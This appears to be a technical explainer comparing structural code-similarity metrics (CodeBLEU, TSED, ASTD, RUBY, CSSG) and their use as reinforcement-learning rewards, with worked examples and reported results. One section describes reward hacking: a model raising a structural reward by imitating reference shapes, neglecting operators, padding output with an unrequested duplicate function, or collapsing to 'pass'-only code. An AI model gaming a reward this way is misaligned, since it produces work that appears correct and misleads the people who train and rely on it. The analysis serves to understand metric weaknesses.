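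Mathur and colleagues compared each output with the reference that gave it the highest score. This is fairer than pooling the references, which can penalise an exact copy of one of them. They took the steady data-flow score as a sign that it captures more of the meaning. The data-flow score was right in this case, but both it and the subtree score would also stay at 1.000 for a candidate that scanned to 2.5 degrees instead of 1.5. The researchers were developing a mock instrument so they could judge the code by what it does.

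### Structural match as a training reward

Researchers also use structural scores to train models. In reinforcement learning, a model generates programs, each program gets a number called a reward, and training makes programs with high rewards more likely. Test results are a natural reward, but they give little guidance early in training, when most programs fail. A structural score needs no tests, and it distinguishes a program that closely resembles the reference from one that is nothing like it.

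PPOCoder, the system in *Execution-based Code Generation using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, was an early example in 2023. When the model finishes a program, PPOCoder adds up subtree and data-flow scores like CodeBLEU's and a third term from running or compiling the code. If there are tests, the third term is 1 for passing them all, −0.3 for failing any, −0.6 for a runtime error and −1 for a compile error. Without tests, it is 1 if the program compiles and −1 if not. PPOCoder also subtracts a penalty at each token if the model moves too far from its starting point.

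With CodeBLEU's structural scores and without the penalty, three of the small programs would receive these rewards:

| Program | Correct? | Reward with tests | Reward without tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| exact copy | yes | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| minus | no | 1.70 | 3.00 |
| inlined | yes | 1.92 | 1.92 |

With tests, the inlined version scores slightly higher than minus. A correct program with a less similar structure could still score lower than minus, since passing the tests with no structural match scores only 1.00. Without tests, minus scores as high as a perfect copy. The paper reports that PPOCoder improved compilation rates and functional correctness over earlier methods, but those gains come from the whole system, not structural match alone.

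*Large Language Model for Verilog Generation with Code-Structure-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2024) relied even more on structure to train a model that writes Verilog, a hardware description language. If the generated code can be parsed into a syntax tree, the reward is ten times that tree's similarity to the reference program's tree. The reward is −5 for valid code that the parser cannot handle and −10 for invalid code. The comparison discards variable names and constants but keeps the types of operators, so it could detect a minus in place of a plus but would miss a wrong constant.

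A more recent use of CodeBLEU's subtree score is SecCoderX, the system in *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (2026), which trains models to write code with fewer security flaws. The reference here is the model's own answer from before the training. The aim is to keep the program doing what it did while the model looks for a safer version. The reward is:

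```text
format + security + length + security · length · (1 + subtree score)
```

The format term is 1 if the code is in a marked code block. The security term is 2 if a second model finds no vulnerability of the kind the prompt was designed to provoke, and 0 otherwise. The length term is 1 if the new program has between 30% fewer and 50% more lines than the old one, −0.5 if it is somewhat shorter, and −2 otherwise.

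A secure program of suitable length gets 8 if it contains all the old subtrees and 6 if it contains none. An insecure copy of the old program gets 2, because the last term is zero. The length limit is needed because an empty program has no vulnerabilities. It also reverses the effect of structure for programs that are too long. A secure program more than 50% longer than the reference gets −7 if it contains every old subtree and −3 if it contains none, which discourages copying the old code and padding it.

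The researchers ran an ablation, removing one term at a time to measure its contribution. They counted the safe programs and scored how well the programs worked, using tests on one benchmark and a language model's judgement on another. They also calculated an effective safety rate, which counts a safe program only to the extent that it works.

| Reward | Safety | Functionality | Effective safety rate |
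|---|---|---|---|
| full | 54.03 | 56.31 | 35.82 |
| without subtree term | 56.00 | 50.76 | 36.36 |
| without length term | 48.30 | 57.13 | 33.52 |
| without security term | 48.08 | 59.69 | 33.21 |

Structural match helped the model keep its programs working, since functionality fell by 5.55 points without it. But safety rose by 1.97 points, and the effective safety rate, which combines the two, rose by 0.54. The paper attributes this to the model's freedom to change the structure, which lets it find more security fixes but also leads it to break more functions. The small gain in the combined rate may be noise, but on that measure the ablation gives no reason to include structural match. The choice of reference also limits structural match, because the model is rewarded for keeping the structure of its old answer even when that answer was wrong.

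### What a model could gain by imitating structure

A model trained on a structural reward can raise it without writing better code. The simplest way is to learn the usual shape of the references and take less care over operators and constants, which the subtree score ignores. Another is to hedge. Suppose a model has learned that references sometimes store a sum before returning it and sometimes return it directly. It could write both:

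```python
def f(x, y):
    return x + y

def h(x, y):
    s = x + y
    return s
```

The subtree score against the reference function is 7/8, or 0.88, compared with 0.25 for the inlined version alone. If the inlined version were the reference, the score would be 5/6, or 0.83. The model gets a high reward either way for including an unrequested second function, because the subtree score measures recall.

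*CorrGRPO* (2026), which trains models on several rewards at once, uses a formula that does penalize extra code. It converts both Python syntax trees to sequences, doubles the length of the parts that match, and divides by the combined length of the two sequences. If a candidate contains the whole reference and is twice as long, it gets 2/3 instead of 1. Code that does not parse gets zero.

Other safeguards have to come from separate terms. *Reinforcement learning to improve large language model-based automated code compliance systems* (2026) describes training a model to write outlines of programs that check rules such as the width of a door. When the researchers removed the rewards for valid syntax and length, the remaining reward terms did not keep the model from collapsing after about 1,000 training steps. It wrote `defcheck_door_width`, without the space after `def`, or a single function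 containing only `pass`, Python's instruction to do nothing.

Syntax trees can also supply a training reward when there is no reference program. In *Noisy Test-Time Reinforcement Learning for Code LLMs* (2026), the model writes several programs for one prompt, and the system groups those whose Python syntax trees are identical after replacing the names of variables, functions and arguments. These groups provide an estimated target for training. Python's tree includes operators but not redundant parentheses, so the renamed and parentheses candidates would join the reference's group and the minus candidate would not. The extra-line and inlined candidates would also be left out. But if a model makes the same mistake in most of its attempts, the largest group consists of wrong programs, and rewarding agreement with it would reinforce the mistake.

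## How TSED measures the edits between two trees

CodeBLEU's subtree score for the parentheses candidate is only 0.38, although the candidate adds just one node. Tree edit distance is the smallest total weight of single-node changes needed to turn one tree into another, so it counts that node once. TSED (Tree Similarity of Edit Distance) converts this distance into a score between 0 and 1.

### Deleting, inserting and relabelling

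The standard distance allows three operations:

- Deleting a node removes it and moves its children up to its parent, in the same order.
- Inserting a node does the reverse. The new node goes under an existing one and can take over some of its children, as long as they are next to one another.
- Relabelling a node changes its label and leaves the rest of the tree alone.

*Revisiting the tree edit distance and its backtracing* (Paaßen, 2018) gives a small example. In the tree `a(b(c, d), e)`, the root `a` has children `b` and `e`, and `b` has children `c` and `d`. To turn this tree into `f(g)`, we can relabel `a` as `f`, delete `b` and `c`, relabel `d` as `g`, and delete `e`. No shorter list of edits works, so the distance is 5 if each edit counts as 1.

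No operation moves a subtree, so if a candidate defines two functions in the opposite order from the reference, the edits must remove nodes in one place and add them in another, except where the functions have the same shape.

### Finding the cheapest edits

Many lists of edits lead from one tree to another, and an algorithm has to find the cheapest without trying them all. Current methods build on one that Zhang and Shasha published in 1989. It compares forests, meaning rows of trees, because deleting a root leaves its children side by side. Let v and w be the rightmost roots of the forests F and G. In simplified form, the recursion is:

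```text
d(F, G) = the smallest of
    d(F without v, G) + cost of deleting v
    d(F, G without w) + cost of inserting w
    d(below v, below w) + d(trees left of v, trees left of w)
        + cost of relabelling v as w
```

If one forest is empty, the distance is the total weight of deleting or inserting every node in the other. Relabelling a node adds nothing to the distance if the labels match.

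Suppose F is the sum in the reference function, a `binary_operator` with two identifiers, and G is the same sum inside a `parenthesized_expression`. If the algorithm deletes `binary_operator` from F, it then has to insert two nodes, which makes three edits in total. If it relabels `binary_operator` as `parenthesized_expression`, the total is two. Inserting `parenthesized_expression` makes the trees identical with one edit, the smallest total, so the distance is 1.

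This recursion reaches the same smaller forests repeatedly, so the algorithm stores their distances in tables. *Pattern Matching in Trees and Strings* (2007) explains that Zhang and Shasha limited the work by starting a new table only for the root and for nodes with a sibling to their left. The reference function has seven such nodes, and their subtrees contain 34 nodes in total, counting repeats. Comparing the function with a tree of the same shape therefore takes 34 × 34, or 1,156, table entries.

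For two trees of n nodes, the running time of Zhang and Shasha's algorithm grows with n⁴ in the worst case, so doubling the size of both trees can multiply the time by 16. Shallow trees take much less time. A later algorithm by Demaine and colleagues reduced the worst case to n³, but *RTED* (Pawlik and Augsten, 2012) points out that this algorithm often hits its worst case on trees that Zhang and Shasha's handles quickly.

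Pawlik and Augsten's solution, RTED, chooses the order of the work for each pair of trees. At every step, an algorithm can remove a root from the left or the right end of a forest, and this choice determines how many smaller problems it has to solve. RTED first finds the strategy in a certain family that produces the fewest smaller problems, then uses it to compute the distance. Its running time still grows with n³ in the worst case, and its memory use grows with n². TSED uses APTED, which is RTED's successor according to PyPI's *APTED algorithm for the Tree Edit Distance*. All these algorithms return the same distance and differ only in speed.

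*Breaking the Cubic Barrier for (Unweighted) Tree Edit Distance* (2021) presents an algorithm that runs in less than cubic time in the worst case when all edits cost the same. Such an algorithm is unlikely to exist for arbitrary edit costs. Neither result matters much for scoring single functions, because their trees are small.

### The formula and the five candidates

Song, Lothritz and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Code Similarity Evaluation with Abstract Syntax Tree Edit Distance*, adapted TSED from database queries to general programming languages and released a tool for 48 of them. It parses both programs with tree-sitter, computes the distance with APTED, and applies this formula:

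```text
TSED = max(0, 1 − distance / number of nodes in the larger tree)
```

The floor at 0 is necessary because the distance can exceed the number of nodes in the larger tree. For example, a chain of ten nodes and a root with nine children are 16 edits apart even if all their labels match, so their score would be −0.6 without the floor.

The table gives the five candidates' scores when every edit counts as 1 and the trees contain only named nodes, labelled by type. The reference tree has 15 nodes.

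| Candidate | Correct? | Nodes | Edits to the reference tree | TSED | Subtree score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| renamed | yes | 15 | none | 15/15 = 1.00 | 1.00 |
| parentheses | yes | 16 | insert `parenthesized_expression` | 15/16 = 0.94 | 0.38 |
| minus | no | 15 | none | 15/15 = 1.00 | 1.00 |
| extra-line | yes | 19 | insert a statement, an assignment, a name and a number | 15/19 = 0.79 | 0.63 |
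| inlined | yes | 11 | delete four nodes, relabel one | 10/15 = 0.67 | 0.25 |

The edits for the inlined candidate are the least obvious. The sum has to end up under a return statement, but the reference's return statement is to the right of the sum, and no edit can move a node. The shortest solution is to relabel the assignment as a return statement and delete four nodes: the expression statement around the assignment, the `s` on the assignment's left side, the old return statement and the `s` below it. The deletions alone would not be enough, because no return statement in the reference has a sum below it.

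The 2024 paper by Song and colleagues compares a function that returns the larger of two numbers using `if` and `else` with one that returns `max(a, b)`. Under these settings, the first has 18 named nodes, the second has 13, and they are ten edits apart. The score is therefore 8/18, or 0.444, which is the value the paper reports.

### A change costs the same at any depth

All three candidates that scored below 1 on subtrees score higher under TSED. An added node counts as one edit whether it is near the root or deep inside nested loops, because its ancestors keep their labels and need no edits. In the function with twenty lines of the form `s = x + y`, adding parentheses to one sum gives a TSED score of 129/130, or 0.99, compared with a clipped subtree score of 0.92.

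Small mistakes also lower the score only slightly. Replacing `y` with `2` in the reference's sum relabels one node and scores 14/15, or 0.93, almost the same as adding the harmless parentheses. The harmful extra line `return 0` adds two nodes and scores 15/17, or 0.88, while the harmless `n = 0` adds four and scores 0.79.

Unlike the subtree score, TSED falls when a candidate contains unrequested code. If a model writes both the inlined function and a second function with the reference's structure, its output has 25 nodes, ten more than the reference. Adding the second function lowers TSED from 0.67 to 15/25, or 0.60, but raises the subtree score from 0.25 to 0.88.

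Dividing by the size of the whole tree makes a short patch look small only if the rest of the program stays the same. *Residual Risk Assessment in Benign Code* (2026) applied a similar formula to pairs of vulnerable and benign functions. The mean similarity was 0.27 for whole trees but 0.82 for only the region the patch modified. The paper attributes the low figure to variation across the full tree. The patches alone could not have caused it, because if two trees are identical outside the parts that differ in the patch, the distance between the trees is at most the distance between those parts.

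### The 2024 experiments

Song and colleagues tested TSED mainly on MBXP, a collection of 974 short programming problems in many languages. Six languages had reference solutions they could run. GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote the candidate programs. The researchers compared TSED with BLEU, Jaccard similarity (the share of distinct elements that two sets have in common), and a score from GPT-4, which they asked to rate the grammatical structure of two programs from 0 to 1. They also ran the programs to check whether their results matched the reference's.

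TSED's correlations with BLEU and Jaccard similarity were between 0.6 and 0.8. TSED was slower than BLEU in most languages, taking almost six times as long for Java. It was still far faster than a request to GPT-3.5, which took more than a second.

Agreement with other similarity scores is only indirect evidence, since they can share the same faults. The averages for correct results look much less favourable. Besides GPT-3.5's programs, Song and colleagues scored the sample programs that come with MBXP:

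| Language | GPT-3.5: mean TSED | GPT-3.5: correct when run | MBXP samples: mean TSED | MBXP samples: correct when run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java | 0.37 | 65.5% | 0.22 | 85.3% |
| Python | 0.19 | 68.4% | 0.16 | 82.2% |
| JavaScript | 0.20 | 68.1% | 0.19 | 78.6% |
| TypeScript | 0.14 | 66.4% | 0.12 | 87.2% |
| Ruby | 0.17 | 64.3% | 0.21 | 58.9% |
| Kotlin | 0.34 | 55.7% | 0.17 | 63.7% |

In all six languages, the set with the higher share of correct programs had the lower mean TSED. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the MBXP samples have low similarity but high correctness, and leave this mismatch for later work.

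They also tried to predict from each score whether a GPT-3.5 program would run correctly. For each measure and language, they searched for the threshold that best separated correct programs from incorrect ones. The table shows how often the predictions were right, next to the result of simply accepting every program:

| Language | TSED | GPT-4 score | BLEU | Jaccard | Accept everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
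| Python | 60.6% | 67.4% | 61.5% | 62.5% | 68.4% |
| Java | 65.0% | 64.0% | 57.6% | 60.2% | 65.5% |
| JavaScript | 60.0% | 62.1% | 52.7% | 58.9% | 68.1% |
| TypeScript | 58.2% | 57.1% | 55.5% | 57.1% | 66.4% |
| Ruby | 53.1% | 68.1% | 44.9% | 56.1% | 64.3% |
| Kotlin | 68.2% | 67.2% | 64.6% | 65.3% | 55.7% |

TSED was more accurate than BLEU in five languages and more accurate than Jaccard similarity in four. But accepting everything was more accurate than TSED in every language except Kotlin. A threshold of 0 would have matched that accuracy, so the threshold search probably favoured F1, which Song and colleagues also report, over accuracy. The TSED thresholds ranged from 0.07 for TypeScript to 0.28 for Kotlin, so a threshold from one language cannot be used in another.

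On other benchmarks, TSED did not always rank models by correctness. On CoderEval's Java tasks, which have longer functions, PanGu-Coder had a slightly higher average TSED than ChatGPT (0.503 versus 0.497), although 25% of its results were correct, compared with 35% of ChatGPT's. Of three models tested on database queries, the one with the highest TSED (0.80) had the lowest share of correct results. TSED did rank the three models that wrote Bash scripts in order of correctness.

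Two examples in the paper illustrate the problem with single programs. The first is a pair of Java fragments that each compute a number in a loop. Their BLEU score is 0.359 and their TSED is 0.8, which Song and colleagues present as a success because the structures are similar and mostly the names and formulas differ. But for an input of 2, one fragment returns 9 and the other returns 1. ChatGPT gave the same pair 0.875 and rated its functional similarity 4 out of 5. The second example is the pair of functions that return the larger of two numbers, which do the same thing but score 0.444.

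### Tuning the costs

Each operation can have its own weight. Song and colleagues varied the three weights on the Java problems and found that insertion worked best at 0.8 and the other two at 1. They caution that other languages may need different weights.

"Best" here meant the highest correlation with GPT-4's similarity scores, not with execution results. Those scores were unstable. When GPT-4 scored the same programs again, its scores differed by 0.18 to 0.20 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1.

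Unequal costs also make the score depend on which tree is turned into the other. The paper defines the distance as the cost of turning the candidate into the reference, so a node missing from the candidate requires an insertion and an extra node requires a deletion. At an insertion cost of 0.8, the inlined candidate's score rises from 0.67 to 0.72, while the extra-line candidate's score stays at 0.79.

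TSED's results also depend on the parser. Its correlations with the other measures became weaker when Song and colleagues replaced tree-sitter with ANTLR, another parsing tool. *Abstract Syntax Tree for Programming Language Understanding and Representation* (2023) found that the two tools build trees of different sizes and levels of abstraction from the same code.

### ASTD, a stricter version for Python

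In their study of masked diffusion models, Kim and colleagues used three edit-distance scores with the same division by the size of the larger tree. Their main score, ASTD (abstract syntax tree distance), measures similarity despite its name. It uses trees from Python's `ast` module, replaces the program's own names with neutral ones, and counts each insertion, deletion or relabelling as 1. They compared it with a version of TSED that uses tree-sitter and counts relabelling as 0.

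Kim and colleagues call TSED "more permissive" because of that free relabelling. Their version measures only how similar two trees are in shape. It gives a perfect score to `raise s` in place of `return s`, and to `x and y` in place of `x + y`, because each pair has the same arrangement of nodes. The version with unit costs counts either mistake as one edit. Song and colleagues used a relabelling cost of 1. Free relabelling would have given their `max` example 0.50 instead of 0.444, so the two papers use the name TSED for different measures.

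ASTD can also detect the minus candidate. Changing `Add` to `Sub` takes one edit in Python's 17-node tree, so minus scores 0.94. The renamed and parentheses candidates score 1.00, so ASTD is the first score here to rank any correct candidate above the wrong one. But the extra-line candidate scores at most 0.81 and the inlined candidate 0.65, so no threshold separates all the correct programs from minus.

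A third score, Coarse ASTD, keeps statements such as loops, assignments and returns as nodes but does not expand the expressions inside them. These are some of the results for one model, Dream-base. For each program, the researchers took the most similar of up to 32 programs that the model had written strictly from left to right, and averaged these best matches:

| Order of generation | Programs compared | TSED | ASTD | Coarse ASTD |
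|---|---|---|---|---|
| most confident token first | both parse | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| random | both parse | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| most confident token first | both pass the tests | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| random | both pass the tests | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.65 |

TSED is higher in every row, as expected, because it gives relabelling zero weight, but all three scores lead to the same conclusion about the order of generation. In the last row, programs by the same model that passed the same tests had an average ASTD of only 0.63, even after a search for the closest match, which shows that correct programs can differ considerably.

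The Rust package documented in Docs.rs' *similarity-core 0.5.2* calculates a score called TSED that, by default, includes a penalty for differences in size. Two TSED values are therefore comparable only if they were calculated with the same parser, labels, edit weights and penalties.

### What researchers measure with TSED

Some recent studies use TSED to measure variation instead of correctness. In *Code Roulette*, Paleyes, Sendyka and colleagues (2026) examined how much a model's code changes when the wording of the prompt changes. They gave 62 programming tasks to GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, then altered the prompts with typing errors, synonyms or paraphrases. They used each model's own answers to the original prompts as the references.

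As the share of mistyped characters rose to 60%, the average TSED fell to about 0.3 and then levelled off. Synonyms had a weaker effect. Even at the highest rate, Gemini stayed above 0.6, while Claude and GPT-4o mini ended just below 0.5. On 22 new, open-ended tasks, answers to the same unaltered prompt had a similarity of only 0.7, and changing 10% of the prompt reduced it to below 0.5. Old LeetCode exercises, which the models had probably seen in training, gave the most stable code.

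Scores plateau at about 0.3 even for code written from a nearly unreadable prompt, because most programs contain functions, assignments and returns in similar arrangements. In the 2024 experiment, GPT-3.5's Python programs averaged only 0.19 against MBXP's references, although more than two thirds of them were correct. The two results come from different tasks and references, but a score of 0.3 clearly does not mean that a program is 30% correct.

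Paleyes and colleagues preferred TSED to BERTScore, which compares texts by a language model's internal representations, partly because BERTScore hardly varied, with all 26,532 values above 0.91. BERTScore also took 20 times as long, even on a powerful graphics processor. TSED doesn't measure what code does, but this matters less for their question, because a developer has to review and maintain the structure of the generated code even when two versions behave alike.

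*TIDE* (Chen, Zhong et al., 2026) uses TSED to keep a search for new algorithms diverse. The system evolves several separate groups of programs and calculates the average TSED between groups, after removing comments and imports and replacing variable names. If two groups have become similar, it copies the best program from one into the other. If they are still different, a language model passes on only a description of the idea, so that the second group keeps its own structure. The system measures each program's quality by running it, so it doesn't need TSED for that.

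In *OPENCLASSGEN*, Rahman, Khatoonabadi and Shihab (2026) directly compared generated code with human-written references. They collected 324,843 Python classes from open-source projects and asked three models to write 300 of them. Each prompt contained a skeleton of the class, with the method headers and any docstrings.

| Model | BLEU | TSED | Share of tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-o4-mini | 0.46 | 0.82 | 0.29 |
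| Claude-4-Sonnet | 0.50 | 0.84 | 0.36 |
| Qwen-3-Coder | 0.49 | 0.84 | 0.35 |

The average TSED was 0.83, but the programs passed only a third of the tests. Rahman and colleagues conclude that the models capture the design of a class better than they produce working code. But part of the similarity comes from the prompt, whose skeleton a model can copy. If the prompt included the header of the small reference function, a candidate with only `pass` as its body would score 7/15, or 0.47.

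A program called Pynguin generated the tests, which covered only 58% of the branches in the human-written classes. Rahman and colleagues treat the pass rate as a conservative lower bound, so the true gap between structure and function may be smaller than measured.

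## How RUBY and CSSG compare dependence graphs

A syntax tree records how the parts of a program nest, but not which statements affect one another. A program dependence graph records those effects. Its nodes are statements and conditions, and its edges show which values a statement uses and which conditions decide whether it runs. *The Program Dependence Graph and Its Use in Optimization* (Ferrante, Ottenstein and Warren, 1987) introduced the graph for compilers, which can use it to find statements that are safe to reorder or run in parallel. The scorers RUBY and CSSG compare programs by the edit distance between the programs' graphs.

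### The graph of the reference function

A data edge runs from one statement to another if the second uses a value that the first computes. A control edge runs from a condition to each statement that it directly controls. Statements that run on every call depend on an entry node instead. With a node for each parameter, the reference function has this graph:

```text
parameter x ───┐
               ├──> s = x + y ───> return s
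parameter y ───┘        ^             ^
                        ┊             ┊
entry of f ┄┄┄┄┄┄┄┄┄┄┄┄┄┴┄┄┄┄┄┄┄┄┄┄┄┄┄┘

───>  data edge        ┄┄┄>  control edge
```

The graph has five nodes and five edges. Parentheses around the sum don't change the graph. The unused line `n = 0` adds one node and a control edge from the entry, wherever it appears in the body. The line's position did affect the score in CodeBLEU's variable-flow comparison.

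Control edges reveal some mistakes that the variable-flow comparison missed. The function `larger` sets `x` to `b` if `b > a` and to `a` otherwise. When a candidate left out the `else`, so that `x = a` always ran, all the data-flow items still matched. But in the candidate's dependence graph, the control edge to `x = a` comes from the entry instead of the condition. The data edge from `x = b` to the return is also missing, because `x = a` always overwrites that value.

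Swapping the two assignments, so that the function returns the smaller number, is harder to detect. If the labels leave out variable names, exchanging the two parameters makes the graphs identical. The programs then differ only in the order of the operands in `b > a`, which a plain dependence graph doesn't record. For the same reason, `x - y` and `y - x` have the same graph.

The edges are also estimates. Ferrante and colleagues note that no algorithm can determine the exact dependences of every program, so an extractor includes all the dependences that might exist.

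### Why graph edit distance is hard to compute

Graph edit distance is the lowest total weight of the operations needed to turn one graph into another, where each operation inserts, deletes or relabels a node or edge. With unit weights, each operation counts as 1. Deleting a node also means deleting every edge attached to it.

The hard part is deciding which node of one graph corresponds to which node of the other. Once the nodes are matched, the distance is easy to calculate. Two graphs with five nodes each allow 5!, or 120, complete pairings, and two graphs with 20 nodes each allow about 2.4 quintillion. Tree edit distance is much easier to compute because its edits preserve the order and nesting of the nodes. *On the Complexity of Graph Edit Distance in Restricted Graph Classes* (Limmer and Kriege, 2026) proves that, without those restrictions, computing the distance is NP-hard even for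 two simple chains with labelled edges. An NP-hard problem has no algorithm that always runs in polynomial time unless P = NP.

Good algorithms avoid most of the pairings by ruling out groups of them early. *A Separator-based Algorithm for the Graph Edit Distance Problem* (Bülte, Mayer and Müller, 2026) reports that the best search methods can handle benchmark graphs of around 50 nodes in reasonable time, and that integer programming has solved some with up to 100. The paper's algorithm reduces the worst case from n! to slightly more than 4ⁿ for graphs that a small set of nodes can split into balanced parts. This is still exponential, and the graph of a program of a few dozen lines can have more than 100 nodes if every operation gets its own node.

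Approximating the distance is faster but less reliable. Bülte and colleagues explain that no polynomial-time method can guarantee a result within any fixed factor of the true distance unless graph isomorphism (deciding whether two graphs are the same apart from their node names) can be solved in polynomial time.

### RUBY and its fallbacks

Tran, Tran and colleagues (2019), in *Does BLEU Score Work for Code Migration?*, designed RUBY for programs translated from one programming language to another. RUBY compares dependence graphs if it can build one for both programs. Otherwise it compares syntax trees, and if that is impossible too, it compares the token sequences:

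```text
graph similarity = 1 − graph edit distance / (size of graph 1 + size of graph 2)

tree similarity  = 1 − tree edit distance / (nodes in tree 1 + nodes in tree 2)

token similarity = 1 − token edit distance / tokens in the longer program
```

The size of a graph is its number of nodes plus its number of edges. Tran and colleagues approximated the graph edit distance with a tool called Exas because computing it exactly is NP-hard.

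Applying the formula to the small graphs above, with exact distances, gives the five candidates the following scores. Each label here contains the kind of node and any operator, but no names or constants.

| Candidate | Correct? | Edits to the reference graph | Graph similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| renamed | yes | none | 20/20 = 1.00 |
| parentheses | yes | none | 20/20 = 1.00 |
| minus | no | relabel the sum | 19/20 = 0.95 |
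| extra-line | yes | insert a node and an edge | 20/22 = 0.91 |
| inlined | yes | relabel a node, delete a node and two edges | 13/17 = 0.76 |

Minus now scores below two of the correct candidates, as it did under ASTD, the stricter tree distance for Python. This ranking depends on the labels, which Tran and colleagues don't specify. If the labels left out operators, minus would score 1.00.

### What the migration study found

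Tran and colleagues collected 34,209 pairs of methods from nine projects that developers had ported from Java to C#. They ran the Java methods through several translation systems and sampled 375 results from each system. A developer with more than eight years of experience in both languages rated each result from 0 (useless) to 4 (does the same as the human-written C# method).

BLEU often disagreed with the ratings. One translation used a counting loop where the reference looped directly over the items. It received the top rating but a BLEU score of 0.4. Another split a call to a parent class's constructor between the method's header and its body. It didn't compile, but its BLEU score was 0.673.

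The researchers also rearranged the output of one system, mppSMT, without changing its BLEU score, which is possible because BLEU depends on the order of tokens within short runs but not on the order of the runs. The average rating, rescaled to a range of 0 to 1, fell from 0.88 to 0.62. The RUBY score fell by about the same amount, 0.258. The experiment shows a fault in BLEU, but it is weak evidence for graphs in particular, because an edit distance between token sequences also depends on token order.

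The next table shows how closely each score agreed with the ratings, measured by Spearman correlation, which compares how the two rank the methods. GNMT is Google's neural translation system, and lpSMT translates phrase by phrase.

| System | BLEU | Token similarity | Tree similarity | Graph similarity | RUBY |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mppSMT | 0.523 | 0.549 | 0.820 | 0.910 | 0.815 |
| lpSMT | 0.570 | 0.533 | 0.786 | 0.823 | 0.747 |
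| GNMT | 0.658 | 0.692 | 0.734 | 0.927 | 0.764 |

RUBY's average correlation is 0.775, compared with 0.583 for BLEU. These correlations come from hundreds of individual programs, rather than the three or four system averages used in the CodeBLEU paper. But the ratings reflect one person's judgement.

Tran and colleagues conclude that more abstract representations reflect meaning better. The table is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because its columns cover different sets of programs. Of the 375 translations from each system, graphs were available for 239 from mppSMT, 75 from lpSMT and 128 from GNMT, and trees for 292, 123 and 155. The graph column therefore leaves out the most badly broken translations, and the study doesn't compare all three measures on the same set.

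For 555 of the 1,125 translations (49%), RUBY had neither a graph nor a tree to compare, so it used only token similarity. Tran and colleagues didn't publish a reference implementation, so *Out of the BLEU* used its own and found that, on Python code, RUBY predicted programmers' judgements no better than machine translation metrics did.

### One score on three scales

A RUBY score of 0.8 can mean different things depending on which comparison produced it. Two trees with the same shape and n nodes each, but no labels in common, get a similarity of 0.5, because relabelling every node takes n edits and the formula divides by 2n. Two token sequences of equal length with nothing in common get 0 if replacing a token counts as one edit. The sequences get −1 if the only edits are deletions and additions, which is how Tran and colleagues describe the edits.

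The inlined candidate has a graph similarity of 0.76. The same program would have a tree similarity of 0.81, computed on the named nodes of tree-sitter's trees, and a token similarity of 0.67, counting only deletions and additions.

This becomes a serious problem when RUBY compares a working program with a broken one. If a model adds an unclosed parenthesis to the reference's sum, a parser that stops at syntax errors can build neither a tree nor a graph. RUBY then falls back to comparing tokens, finds one added token among 16, and returns 0.94. The function cannot run, yet it scores well above the correct inlined version. The failed parse is strong evidence of an error, but RUBY uses it only to choose a formula.

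### How CSSG builds its graphs

CSSG (Code Similarity using Semantic Graphs), which Lu and colleagues introduced in January 2026, uses one kind of graph throughout. It calculates the score in these steps:

1. Joern, an open-source code analysis tool, extracts a dependence graph for each function.
2. CSSG gives the nodes normalised labels for the type of operation, the class of identifier or the type of constant.
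3. It adds a root node and connects it to the entry of every function, so that the whole snippet forms one graph.
4. It adds an edge from each function call to the entry of the function called. A function that calls itself therefore creates a cycle, which a tree cannot contain.
5. It pairs the two root nodes and looks for the cheapest edits between the graphs. Function nodes match only if their names are identical, and other nodes match only if their normalised labels are identical.
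6. It counts every insertion, deletion and substitution as 1 and divides the total by the number of nodes and edges in both graphs. The score is 1 minus the result.

The divisor is the cost of deleting one whole graph and inserting the other. The score never quite reaches 0, because the two roots always match.

The data edges distinguish Lu and colleagues' two snippets, one with `z = x + 1` and the other with `z = y + 1`. The statement that sets `z` has an edge from `x = 1` in the first snippet and from `y = x + 1` in the second.

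CSSG also distinguishes minus from the reference, because its labels include operation types. The addition and subtraction nodes have different labels and don't match, although all the edges are the same. CodeBLEU's subtree score and TSED both gave minus a perfect score. CSSG still cannot distinguish two numbers of the same type, such as the 10 in `range(10)` and the 9 in `range(9)`, if the label contains only the constant's type.

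The rule about function names affects the renamed candidate, whose function is called `g` instead of `f`. How much it loses depends on what happens to nodes that don't match. If an edit can turn one into the other, the change counts as 1. If the rule forbids any pairing, the edits have to delete the node and all its edges and then insert the new ones. Lu and colleagues' description allows either reading. With a root added to the small graphs above, the two readings give these scores:

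| Candidate | Correct? | Substitution allowed | Deletion and insertion required |
|---|---|---|---|
| renamed | yes | 0.96 | 0.67 |
| parentheses | yes | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| minus | no | 0.96 | 0.58 |
| extra-line | yes | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| inlined | yes | 0.81 | 0.48 |

Joern's graphs are more detailed, so the actual scores would differ. In this simplified version, if substitution is allowed, a harmless change of name lowers the score as much as the wrong operator does. If it isn't, the candidate with the wrong operator scores lower than the renamed one, but the inlined one scores even lower. In either case, no threshold separates the correct programs from the wrong one.

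Requiring the same name makes sense when the prompt specifies it, but less so for helper functions, whose names the model is free to choose.

### The CodeContests+ experiment

Lu and colleagues tested CSSG on CodeContests+, a collection of 11,690 competitive programming problems with more than 13 million correct and incorrect submissions. For each test they took two correct solutions and one wrong solution to the same problem, and used one of the correct solutions as the reference. A useful score should usually be higher for the other correct solution than for the wrong one.

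They had 10,647 such triplets in C++, 7,043 in Python and 9,299 in Java. They used Cohen's d to measure how well each score separated correct solutions from wrong ones. Cohen's d is the difference between the two groups' average scores divided by their pooled standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores vary within the groups. A d of 0 means the averages are equal, and a negative d means wrong solutions scored higher on average.

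| Score | C++ | Python | Java | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSSG | 0.223 | 0.213 | 0.046 | 0.161 |
| TSED | 0.179 | 0.211 | −0.020 | 0.123 |
| CodeBLEU | 0.084 | 0.086 | 0.018 | 0.063 |
| Jaccard | 0.102 | 0.055 | −0.024 | 0.044 |
| BLEU | 0.122 | 0.027 | −0.028 | 0.040 |

CSSG ranks first in all three languages, but its scores for correct and wrong solutions differ very little. A d of 0.2 is usually considered small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, and CSSG averages only 0.161. If the scores in both groups were normally distributed with equal spread, a randomly chosen correct solution would score higher than a randomly chosen wrong one about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

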